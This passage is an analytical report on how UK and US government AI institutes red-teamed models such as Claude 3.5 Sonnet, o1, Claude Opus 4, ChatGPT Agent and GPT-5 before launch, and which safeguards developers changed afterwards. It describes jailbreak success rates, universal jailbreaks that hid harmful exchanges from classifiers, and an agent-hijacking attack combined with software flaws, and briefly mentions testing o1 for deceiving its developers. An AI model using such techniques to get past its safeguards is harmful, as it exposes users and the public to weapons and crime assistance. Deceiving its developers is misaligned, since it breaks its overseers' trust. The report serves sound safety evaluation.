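Both developers concluded that testers find more when they have continuous access. OpenAI wrote that ongoing work can "go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". Anthropic said that outside testers gradually become experts in a particular system, which lets them find more complicated weaknesses. CAISI, for example, had early access to ChatGPT Agent and continued testing it after release. Its team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, and worked out only after further analysis how to combine them with another kind of attack to get past the product's protections. A team that had to report after its first look might have recorded both flaws as harmless.

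The companies had an interest in presenting these partnerships as productive, but the reasons they gave are plausible and fit the institutes' own complaints about the short tests of 2024. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the extra time, because the testers in 2025 also had internal documents, unprotected models and direct help from the developers' engineers, any of which could have led to more findings in a single week. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for an ordinary attacker to discover without this help and while risking a ban.

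Continuous access also makes the effects of testing harder for outsiders to see. A developer that repairs its safeguards every week for three months can launch on the planned date with a product quite different from the one the testers first received, and the public sees only the final version.

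## Did the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 change either model?

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and gave both developers their initial findings before launch. The institutes' two reports describe no resulting change to either model, and neither do the documents the developers published at launch. The reports are still detailed enough to judge whether the tests found anything a developer might have wanted to fix.

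### The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet

UK AISI had already tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own. Anthropic disclosed this when it launched that version in June 2024, and said the institute had shared the results with US AISI. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called the disclosure "a rare move" and expected UK AISI to publish some of its results, but none appeared on the institute's blog.

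Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* mentions the institute's test but none of its findings. It explains that Anthropic had set "thresholds of concern" for its own tests of weapons knowledge, hacking and autonomous work. If the model had crossed one, a council of senior staff and outside experts would have decided whether it needed more testing or stronger protection. The model crossed none, and Anthropic placed it at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its category for models that it believes pose no risk of catastrophic harm.

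Anthropic published a procedure under which its own test results could lead to changes in the model, but it described no similar procedure for UK AISI's results. Those results may still have influenced the release decision.

### How the joint tests worked

Each institute ran its own tests of the upgraded Sonnet and o1, and the institutes worked together on methods and interpretation. Both compared each new model with "reference models" that the public could already use, such as GPT-4o and the June version of Sonnet. If a new model is no better at hacking than those already available, holding it back would prevent little harm.

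US AISI's hacking test was Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into a practice system or crack a code to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters that a computer can check. The fastest human team on each challenge had taken between two minutes for the easiest and about 25 hours for the hardest. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, and US AISI's main score counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. This is a reasonable way to measure risk, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked and try again if it hasn't.

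UK AISI used 47 challenges of the same type. Fifteen came from a public competition, and the institute's own staff and outside experts had written the other 32 privately, partly to keep them out of models' training data. Reviewers rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it:

- A "technical non-expert" has some technical skill, as a software engineer does, but little or no knowledge of cybersecurity.
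- An "apprentice" has worked in cybersecurity for one to three years.
- A "practitioner" has worked in it for three to ten years, and an "expert" is a veteran.

Most of the challenges were at the two lowest levels, and none were at the level of hackers working for a government. The test could therefore show that a model was weaker than a junior professional, but measure little beyond that.

Both institutes also tested whether the models could do the work of AI engineers. They reasoned that a model that cannot hack might still help someone build one that can. US AISI gave the models nine tasks from a public set called MLAgentBench, in which the model has to improve another machine-learning system. One task was to train a system to identify sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of 0% meant no improvement on the starting point, and 100% meant matching the best human result. UK AISI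 had its own set of software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks, more than half of which it had adapted from the nonprofit evaluator METR.

The biology test consisted of 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory research. They covered DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory procedures, and the figures and tables in research papers. US AISI tested each model twice on the sequence and cloning questions, first alone and then with software for analysing DNA. The human experts in the comparison had been able to use such tools, and a real user of the model could too.

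### How the two models scored

The table shows the main results, with the best score among the reference models in each report.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK hacking challenges, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK hacking challenges, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
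| US machine-learning tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 US hacking challenges, one fewer than the best reference model. Judging by the results for individual challenges, OpenAI's o1-preview and the June version of Sonnet each solved 14.

Even a gap of several challenges could be due to chance, because a different selection of 40 might have favoured a different model. US AISI and UK AISI expressed this uncertainty as a standard error. For a score of 35% on 40 challenges, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 39), or about 7.6 percentage points. In the Sonnet report, US AISI concluded that any difference between the upgraded Sonnet and the best reference models on these challenges was smaller than the measurement error.

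The result for o1 looks stronger but is also uncertain. o1 scored 45%, with a standard error of 8 points, so the ranges around the two scores overlap. Comparing the models challenge by challenge is more informative, since they all faced the same ones. o1 solved every challenge that any reference model solved, and three that none of them did. It solved 18 in total, including all 14 that the best reference model solved, so the two differed on only four. If each model had been equally likely to win each of those four, o1 would have won them all one time in 16. This is some evidence that o1 was better, but not strong evidence.

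The three challenges that only o1 solved all involved cryptography. It solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. The fastest human teams took between 36 and 65 minutes to solve them. Neither o1 nor the upgraded Sonnet solved any of the 16 challenges that took the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

On UK AISI's challenges, o1 did no better than the existing models. The institute's staff had also helped the upgraded Sonnet with some of the tasks it failed, to see how much assistance it needed. One apprentice-level task involved breaking into a website by tampering with a cookie, a small file that a browser stores. Staff gave the model the correct strategy and part of the code, but it still couldn't write a working attack. In a harder task with three security flaws, it regularly found two but couldn't exploit the cryptographic one, even with hints. So, at least in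 these tasks, help from a person with some expertise would not have made the model much more dangerous.

### Why the same model scored differently in the two reports

The upgraded Sonnet scored 32.5% on the US hacking challenges in the November report and 35% in December, when it served as a reference model for o1. The June version fell from 35% to 32.5%. The institutes did not explain these differences, but US AISI had rerun the reference models after adapting the software through which the models worked, partly to cope with o1's faulty tool use.

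On one web-hacking challenge, the upgraded Sonnet's success rate rose from 70% of attempts to 100%, the June Sonnet's from 40% to 100%, o1-preview's from 60% to 100% and GPT-4o's from 20% to 40%. Better testing software is a more plausible explanation than luck, because all four models improved on the same challenge at the same time.

The upgraded Sonnet's score on UK AISI's apprentice-level challenges rose from 36% to 46%, but the model solved only one more challenge. It solved five of the 14 counted in the first report and six of the 13 counted in the second. The technical report on o1 is also inconsistent, giving o1's own score at this level as 46% in one place and 36% in another. The institutes' shorter summary gives 36%.

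The largest shift was in the machine-learning tasks. The June Sonnet averaged 46% in the detailed results of the first report and 30% in the second. One task is missing from the second set of results, but excluding it from the first only lowers that average to 44%. US AISI had also raised the limit on each attempt from 60 messages to 100, set a new limit on how long the model's tools could run, and increased the number of attempts from five to ten. On a task to make a language model run faster, the June Sonnet's average fell from 47% to 3%.

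The June Sonnet was a finished, publicly available model, and nothing in the reports suggests that Anthropic had altered it. Its score still changed by more than the 11 points separating it from the upgraded Sonnet in the first report. The institutes acknowledged in the o1 report that their error bars do not cover this kind of variation. A developer whose new model scored ten points above the old one would have had good reason to wait for more evidence before changing anything.

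### Biology, with and without software tools

Without tools, the upgraded Sonnet did significantly worse than human experts on every set of biology questions except the one about reading tables. With tools, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The tools made no clear difference on cloning questions, where it still did much worse than the experts.

The results for o1 were similar. It came close to the experts on sequences with tools. It matched them on cloning when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

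US AISI also checked whether the multiple-choice format inflated the models' scores. It rewrote 200 of the questions about sequences as open-ended questions, and o1 and most of the other models generally did worse. But many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379 for the length of a piece of DNA, and a biologist might have found them nearly as useful as the correct ones.

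These results are fairly limited evidence about weapons. US AISI said in the Sonnet report that it had tested practical research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons, and in the o1 report that it was still uncertain how the model's abilities might translate into real-world risk. It recommended studies in which people attempt laboratory work with and without a model's help.

UK AISI also tested both models in biology, but in each report it said only that it was not publishing those findings "at this time". It may have worried that a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens would help someone plan an attack. Outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI found anything more serious than the American testers did.

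### Getting past Sonnet's safeguards

The clearest finding in either report was that testers could get past the upgraded Sonnet's built-in safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI report in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that US AISI did so "in most cases" and UK AISI could do so routinely. Both tested only the model's own refusals.

US AISI took requests about cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It tried each request alone and then with each of four jailbreaks, most of which were already public and one of which was UK AISI's own. A language model graded the answers from 1 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. With each of the jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5, meaning they covered all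 the main points accurately and in detail.

The grades are only approximate. US AISI had compared the grader's scores with its staff's on 50 answers, and they matched exactly on 32 and were within one point on 47. The grades are accurate enough to show that the jailbreaks worked, but not to rank them.

UK AISI used HarmBench, AgentHarm, and part of a private set of requests for help with crimes, which it had developed in consultation with the Home Office. In AgentHarm, the model has to carry out a harmful task with simulated tools, such as an imitation search engine. Without a jailbreak, the upgraded Sonnet cooperated with 12.9% of these tasks. With a simple jailbreak template that worked across different tasks, it cooperated with 84.4%.

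Some jailbreaks that make a model comply also make it less capable, so its answers may be of little use. UK AISI tested for this by adding its main jailbreak to harmless science questions. The model answered 60.6% correctly without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it. The institute concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests.

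UK AISI had developed that main jailbreak against the June version of Sonnet, using a publicly known method. It also tried two other public attacks on both versions, which gives some idea of whether the safeguards improved in the four months between releases.

| Attack | Measure | June Sonnet | Upgraded Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's main jailbreak, HarmBench | Success on one attempt | 98.7% | 77.8% |
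| UK AISI's main jailbreak, private crime requests | Success on one attempt | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Second public attack | Success on one attempt | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Second public attack | Success within five attempts | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Third public attack | Success within 20 attempts | 53% | 19% |

The main jailbreak was less reliable on the newer model, but five attempts were still enough to get an answer to 97.8% of the HarmBench requests. Anthropic may not have made the model more resistant to this attack. US AISI and UK AISI noted that an attack tuned to one model usually works less well on another, and UK AISI had not retuned this one. The second attack worked better on the newer model and the third worked much less well, though UK AISI described its results for the third as exploratory. If the June test had prompted Anthropic to strengthen the model against jailbreaks in general, the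 improvement would probably have been more consistent.

These numbers can't show whether Anthropic ignored a warning, because UK AISI did not say when it developed the main jailbreak or whether Anthropic received a copy before finishing the upgraded model.

The o1 report has no section on safeguards, so the institutes published no findings about the kind of flaw in o1 that developers can fix most easily. They gave no reason for the omission, but jailbreaking an early version without all its safeguards would have revealed little about the product people were going to use.

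### What the developers published

The institutes published their findings only after the launches, on 19 November 2024 for Sonnet and 18 December for o1, so at launch the public could rely only on the developers' documents.

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test in one sentence, which appears twice and is repeated in Anthropic's launch announcement. The sentence names the two institutes but gives no results. OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1 also mentions the joint test in one sentence, and adds that the evaluations were "not included in this report". Both companies introduced the test with the phrase "as part of our continued effort to partner with external experts", so they may have agreed the wording with the institutes.

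OpenAI was much more open about its private testers. The system card has several paragraphs on Apollo Research, which tested whether o1 would deceive its developers, and METR, which tested how well it could work independently. It also gives success rates from a public jailbreaking contest run by Gray Swan. So OpenAI had no general policy against including outsiders' results. It might have been waiting for the institutes to publish first, or the institutes might have asked it to wait.

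Both developers described new safeguards. Anthropic had trained the upgraded Sonnet to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions to change what the model does. It had also built classifiers to detect misuse of the model's main new feature, the ability to operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. The institutes' published tests did not cover this feature, as their agents worked mainly through typed commands and scripts. The classifiers more likely came from Anthropic's own testing, which had identified risks such as the mass creation of fake accounts.

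Anthropic's figures also show that the upgraded Sonnet refused 89.2% of toxic requests, compared with 96.4% for its predecessor, and 5.3% of harmless requests in the same test, compared with 11.0%. One would expect both drops if the company had been trying to make the model less overcautious. They don't look like a response to a government finding that the model was too easy to misuse.

For o1, OpenAI listed measures including the removal of sensitive weapons material from the training data, new rules on refusals and closer monitoring of users. It said it had strengthened these measures because its own ratings for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks had recently risen to "medium". It did not credit the institutes with any of the measures.

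OpenAI's tests and US AISI's gave conflicting results on o1's hacking ability. OpenAI gave o1 more than a hundred challenges from hacking competitions, with 12 attempts at each. o1 solved 13% of the professional-level challenges and o1-preview solved 16%. At the college level, o1 solved 13% and o1-preview 25%. OpenAI concluded that o1 was no better at hacking than o1-preview, and rated the risk "low". US AISI had found o1 ahead, 45% to 35%.

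Both results could be correct, because the challenges, the versions of o1 and the software around them all differed. OpenAI did not discuss the discrepancy in its section on hacking, but doing so would probably not have affected the launch. Under the company's rules at the time, it could release any model whose risks it rated "medium" or lower after adding safeguards. To stop o1's release, US AISI's result would have had to raise the rating by two levels, to "high", and three extra cryptography challenges were far from enough for that.

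None of these documents mentions a postponed launch or a restriction on customers as a result of the tests. Staff at the institutes or the companies may have described a change elsewhere, or made one that nobody has described.

### Nothing alarming, or nothing done?

One explanation for the lack of visible changes is that the institutes found nothing alarming. Judging by the published results, this is probably correct for the models' capabilities. In most of the tests, the upgraded Sonnet and o1 performed about as well as models already on sale, and the exceptions were small or uncertain. Anthropic also ran its own tests and found the upgraded Sonnet more capable than its predecessor in every area of risk it examined, but not enough to need the stronger protections of its next safety level, ASL-3.

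The institutes also did not set a score that would count as a failure. In both reports, they warned readers not to treat the results as showing whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". This was sensible given how uncertain the scores were, but it left each developer to decide what a result meant for its launch. It is uncertain whether the tests changed either model, mainly because UK AISI did not publish its biology results. The developers would have known if those results were worrying, but the public can't tell.

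The other explanation is that the developers did not act on the institutes' findings, which fits the safeguard results better. The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* argued that the findings on biology and safeguards revealed "significant shortcomings" and raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety. This seems fair for safeguards, since a user needed little more than a known trick to get detailed answers to most of the harmful requests. It is less convincing for biology, because the most impressive score was in a multiple-choice test of general research skills, and the model was still weaker than experts in most of the other tests.

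Anthropic could have had defensible reasons for accepting the risk and launching without a fix. The institutes described the weakness as consistent with earlier research on other companies' models, so people could still have jailbroken those models if Anthropic had delayed Sonnet. If Anthropic was right that Sonnet could not help much with a catastrophe, jailbreaking it would also have been less dangerous. And the short testing window would have left little time for retraining. But none of these reasons suggests that the test led Anthropic to reduce the risk.

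Anthropic could also have blocked some of the jailbreaks between the test and the launch without announcing it. The institutes' results cannot rule this out, because they tested a version that Anthropic supplied before release. But the institutes had four weeks after the launch to report a fix, and both they and Anthropic would have had reason to publicise one. The institutes could have settled the question by trying the same jailbreaks on the public version. Both said they planned more extensive tests after deployment, but the November report does not compare the two versions.

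## What did Anthropic and OpenAI say they changed after the tests of 2025?

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of faults that UK AISI and CAISI had found in its products and of how it had responded. Neither company had credited the institutes with any change in 2024. Every change they described in 2025 was to a safeguard or to a product's security.

The table lists the main changes. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, ChatGPT Agent on 17 July, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August.

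| Product | What the testers found | What the developer did | Before or after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Weaknesses in early classifiers | Patched them | Anthropic gave no date |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | A universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges | Redesigned its safeguards | Anthropic gave no date |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Other ways to disguise requests and answers | Improved its detection and filters | Anthropic gave no date |
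| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | A universal jailbreak found with an automated system | Was still using it to improve the safeguards in September | After |
| ChatGPT Agent | Seven universal attacks on the biology safeguards | Patched all seven | Before |
| ChatGPT Agent | Two security flaws, and an attack that used them | Fixed them within one business day | After |
| GPT-5 | One jailbreak that got past every safeguard | Was still patching it when the system card came out | Probably after |
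| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | More than a dozen faults in the biology safeguards, probably including some of those above | Fixed the product, the enforcement of its rules and its classifiers | Some before, others undated |

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, one level above the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the model's system card, Anthropic called this a precaution. The company had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but could no longer rule it out.

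The higher level required stronger protection against misuse, and Anthropic relied mainly on Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained to block help with such weapons. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company expected that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A trick that worked on one question would help such a person little, so the company concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Anthropic did not intend the classifiers it launched with Opus 4 to stop other kinds of misuse.

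UK AISI and CAISI each attacked several versions of the classifiers and found faults before and after Anthropic put them into use. Anthropic described five kinds of finding. In one, the testers fooled early classifiers by adding false information to a request, and Anthropic patched the weakness. In two others, they disguised dangerous material so the classifiers did not recognise it, and Anthropic improved its detection and filters. The testers also built an automated system that refined attacks step by step and had recently turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. In September, Anthropic was still using the result to strengthen its safeguards.

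The remaining finding led to the largest change. The testers had developed a universal jailbreak that hid whole harmful exchanges from the classifiers. Anthropic wrote that the discovery "prompted us to fundamentally restructure our safeguard architecture" to address the whole class of weakness rather than that one jailbreak. This is the clearest statement by either company that a government finding changed the design of a safeguard. Anthropic did not describe the new design or publish a measure of how much better it worked.

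Anthropic's safeguards report estimates that the company can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, and that a new defence or a change of architecture takes weeks to months. Most of the time for an adjustment is spent deploying it, since Anthropic could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two.

Anthropic also tested how much protection a patch gives against attacks that nobody has yet reported. It took about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had used against an earlier system and divided them by date. A language model wrote variations on the jailbreaks in the earlier half, and Anthropic trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. So a tester who reports one jailbreak can help block others, at least when the later attacks come from the same group of people and probably resemble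 the earlier ones. But on some sets of harmless questions, including one on advanced biology, the share that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

If the redesign took as long as Anthropic's estimate suggests, either the testers found the jailbreak well before Opus 4 launched or Anthropic released it with the old design. The company did not say which. It could also have introduced the new design with Opus 4.1, about eleven weeks later.

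The documents Anthropic published in May do not show whether the government tests led to any changes. The system card for Opus 4 mentions joint testing by the two institutes before launch, covering weapons, hacking and autonomous work, but reports no findings or resulting changes. It does describe changes that followed from the work of Anthropic's own staff. For example, they noticed that an early version sometimes gave too much detail when answering questions about children before the user's purpose was clear, and the training team improved this in later versions. The safeguards report mentions tests by "external partners" without naming either institute. Anthropic removed sensitive material from the public version of that report, so it may have left out problems it had not finished fixing.

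The institutes may also have influenced the decision to put Opus 4 under the higher safety level. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made that decision. The evidence they had included "third-party assessments", and the system card describes the institutes' test under that heading. If the government tests influenced the decision, they had a larger effect than any of the patches, because the classifiers came with the higher level. But Anthropic did not attribute the decision to the institutes. It mainly cited its own tests and reports from other outside testers, several of whom found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tried before.

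### OpenAI's biology safeguards

ChatGPT Agent can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution, and gave it several layers of protection:

1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and to avoid detailed practical advice on research that could serve either a good or a bad purpose.
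2. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about biology.
3. If it is, a slower model that reasons about the content decides whether the user may see the answer.
4. Automated systems and human reviewers look for users who keep trying to get dangerous material, and ban them.

UK AISI and CAISI tested prototypes of these protections before launch, starting with an earlier set of safeguards on the model o3. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), four rounds of testing and patching produced seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI patched all seven. It seems to credit UK AISI with most or all of them, since it then praises the institute's work as "thorough and instructive".

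This is the best evidence from 2025 that government testing changed a product before its release. OpenAI published the card on launch day, two months before its longer account, and gave a specific number of attacks. But the testers used specific questions OpenAI had supplied, so the result provides little evidence about dangerous requests the company had not thought of. OpenAI also planned to send the updated system back to the testers, who had apparently not yet confirmed that every patch worked.

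GPT-5 followed in August. It used the same monitoring models as ChatGPT Agent, so any improvements OpenAI had made to them in response to the earlier attacks would have protected GPT-5 too. UK AISI found several new ways to get past GPT-5's trained refusals without making its answers worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the dangerous answers from all but one of these jailbreaks. The remaining one got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was still working on a patch. If OpenAI published that statement at launch, as it had done for ChatGPT Agent, it released GPT-5 with a known weakness in its biology safeguards.

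In September, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities between May and August. It described three kinds of response:

- Some reports led to engineering changes in the product. UK AISI had found settings that let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.
- Some led to corrections in how OpenAI's systems enforced its policies.
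- Others led OpenAI to give its classifiers extra training. The company also collected UK AISI's universal jailbreaks against the monitors into a test set, which it used to measure and improve them.

The first kind is a good reason to test the whole product, because a harmful message that bypasses the monitor will get through however good the monitor is, and a tester with access only to the model would never find the gap. OpenAI did not say that every report led to a fix, divide the reports between the two products, or give their dates. The seven attacks on ChatGPT Agent are probably among these reports, so adding the two numbers would count some faults twice.

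### The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's main contribution was to look for ways an outsider could turn ChatGPT Agent against its user. The product often works inside a user's accounts, for example to read email or make a purchase, so someone who takes control of it may be able to act as that user.

The team found two previously unknown flaws, both ordinary software vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. To do this, CAISI had to combine the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

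This is the most precise claim in either company's account, but it concerns a product that people were already using. CAISI's early access had helped the team understand how OpenAI had built ChatGPT Agent, so testing before the launch may have led to the later fix. OpenAI did not say how long the flaws had been open to attack, or whether anyone else had found them.

A 50% success rate is high for an attack of this kind, because a criminal could try it on many people. OpenAI would probably have acted quickly on such a finding whoever reported it. The case therefore shows that CAISI could find a serious fault, but it is weaker evidence of whether a developer would accept a government finding that was expensive to act on.

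CAISI also tested GPT-5 before launch, under an updated agreement with OpenAI. The tests covered the model's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. OpenAI's system card gives no results from these tests and mentions no changes made because of them.

### Why the findings did not hold up a launch

Neither company mentioned postponing a launch because of the institutes' findings. One reason is probably that most of the fixes were quick enough to make in the weeks before a launch.

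The companies had also set standards that a product could meet while people were still finding jailbreaks. Anthropic interpreted its safety policy as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to a weapon. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. OpenAI required its safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It accepted that people might find new universal jailbreaks after launch, and relied on account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and rapid repairs to limit the damage.

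OpenAI argued that an ordinary attacker developing UK AISI's last jailbreak of GPT-5 would have set off many warnings and eventually lost the account. The argument is reasonable for someone working alone under one name. It is weaker for someone who gets a finished jailbreak from somebody else and doesn't need to experiment, or for an attacker who can open many accounts, although OpenAI had measures against that as well.

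Under standards like these, a single jailbreak is unlikely to stop a launch. A tester would have to show that the safeguards as a whole were too weak, for example that moderately skilled people could regularly find new jailbreaks faster than the company could fix them. Neither account describes such a finding by a government.

### Who else supports the companies' accounts

The institutes endorsed both accounts without publishing any evidence of their own. UK AISI welcomed the two posts in a short statement the same day, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, and confirmed that both companies had given it details of their safeguards and tools that were not public. In the US, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) went further, citing "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations",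 but it refers readers to the companies for the details.

These endorsements have some value because the testers knew what they had reported and kept testing later versions, so they would probably have noticed if a company had claimed a fix it hadn't made. But a government body that depends on companies for voluntary access has good reason not to contradict them in public. The companies also chose which findings to describe, and OpenAI called its selection "examples". They may have left out findings that they rejected or could not fix.

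But some of their disclosures were unflattering. OpenAI told its customers that an outsider could have taken over their sessions, and Anthropic admitted that a jailbreak had exposed a basic weakness in its design. Companies do not usually invent such faults, though they can admit them more easily after fixing them.

It is harder to tell whether the companies would have made the same changes without the institutes, since other people were attacking the same safeguards. OpenAI had hired 16 testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety to look for jailbreaks in ChatGPT Agent. They made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's limits for biological risk. For each of those, OpenAI either fixed the cause before launch or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours on the same product and found three partial weaknesses. Some of these testers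 may well have found the same faults as UK AISI.

For GPT-5, there is better evidence that UK AISI found something the others missed. The system card reports the results of three other groups that looked for jailbreaks:

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 people with doctorates in biology | About 380 hours | 46 possible jailbreaks; three gave practically useful information, which the monitor would have blocked |
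| FAR.AI | 80 hours | One possible attack past the monitoring, but with much worse answers |
| Participants on Gray Swan's testing platform | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports; OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found none that was both harmful and able to get past the monitor |
| UK AISI | OpenAI gave no total | One jailbreak that got past every layer |

No other group is reported to have found an attack that evaded all the safeguards and still produced good answers, so without UK AISI, OpenAI might not have known about the jailbreak when it launched GPT-5. But UK AISI had worked on OpenAI's safeguards since May and could read the monitor's reasoning. A private organisation with the same time and access might have found the jailbreak too.

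There is no similar comparison for Anthropic. The company offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and wrote in its safeguards report that this programme and other testing had uncovered several effective methods. An earlier public contest also suggests that determined outsiders could sometimes succeed. Of the 339 people who got past a set of classifiers for chemical weapons on the first of eight questions, four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. So someone else might eventually have found the weakness that led to Anthropic's redesign, but nobody can say when, or whether they would have reported it.

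### How much harder safeguards became to break

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on its tests of more than 30 systems over two years. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, though some of the jailbreaks had become much harder to find.

To measure this, the institute recorded how long an expert needed to find a universal attack, one that made a system answer most of a set of harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expected a novice to take far longer.

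Progress was much more uneven than that figure suggests. Xander Davies leads UK AISI's red team, whose staff act as attackers. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives approximate times for some other comparisons.

| What the team compared | Faster to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older) | More than 7 hours (newer) |
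| One model, two kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The same product could therefore have strong protection against biological misuse and very little against other crimes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, were also much easier to break. Users can remove the trained refusals with little effort and switch off any separate monitor, and the developer cannot patch copies that have already been downloaded.

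Davies called the time needed for an attack "a pretty rough metric". The result depends on who is attacking and what they already know. If the public attack had failed on the older system, the expert might have spent several hours on it too, and the ratio would have been far smaller. The institute did not name the systems or say whether the same company had made both, so the comparison may partly reflect a difference between developers. It also gave no error range for the 40-fold figure, which came from one comparison.

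The figure may be too low. Davies said his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress, so the attackers of 2025 were probably more skilled than those who had broken the earlier system, yet they still needed much longer.

By May 2026, stronger protection may have spread beyond biology. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. That is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies had given for requests outside biology, although he was describing a different model and did not mention hacking separately. The article also reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

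The quality of a jailbroken model's answers matters as well as the time. Anthropic tested one jailbreak by asking people with scientific training but no experience in biology to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight used a safeguarded model with the jailbreak, eight used a model without safeguards and eight had only the internet. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better. The groups were small, and Anthropic warned that other jailbreaks might not reduce the quality of a model's answers as much. UK AISI reported that its universal jailbreaks usually produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

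### How much of the improvement is due to the institutes

UK AISI found that the strength of safeguards depended mainly on how much effort and money a developer had put into building, testing and deploying them. More capable models were not necessarily much harder to break. In a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in how well models resisted attack.

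UK AISI attributed the recent progress to better safety training, extra monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and more effort to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. Anthropic and OpenAI developed the training and monitoring themselves. They introduced their strongest biology protections when they decided, under their own policies, that a model might be dangerous enough to need them. UK AISI's tests contributed directly to the work on jailbreaks, and its reports also helped the companies improve their monitoring.

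According to the times Davies gave, one model took about 30 times as long to break on biological misuse, where it had dedicated protection, as on other harmful requests. That gap is nearly as large as the 40-fold improvement between the two systems released six months apart. As a rough estimate, then, most of the improvement probably came from the companies' decision to build dedicated protection for biology. The institutes then helped to improve that protection, but nobody has measured by how much.

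To measure the effect of the fixes that followed the institutes' reports, equally skilled testers would have to attack the same product before and after the fixes, with each group seeing only one version. Neither the companies nor the institutes have published such a test. The closest substitute is UK AISI's opinion of OpenAI's biology safeguards, which OpenAI included in its September account. The institute believed that the full system had become substantially stronger while the two worked together. By the end, its experts needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they triggered so many warnings while searching that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

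OpenAI had many other people working on those safeguards over the same months, so not all of the improvement can be due to UK AISI. But the institute supplied a series of attacks, saw how OpenAI responded, and then found the product harder to break. Davies described the same routine to The New York Times the following spring, saying that after his team reports a problem, the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us".

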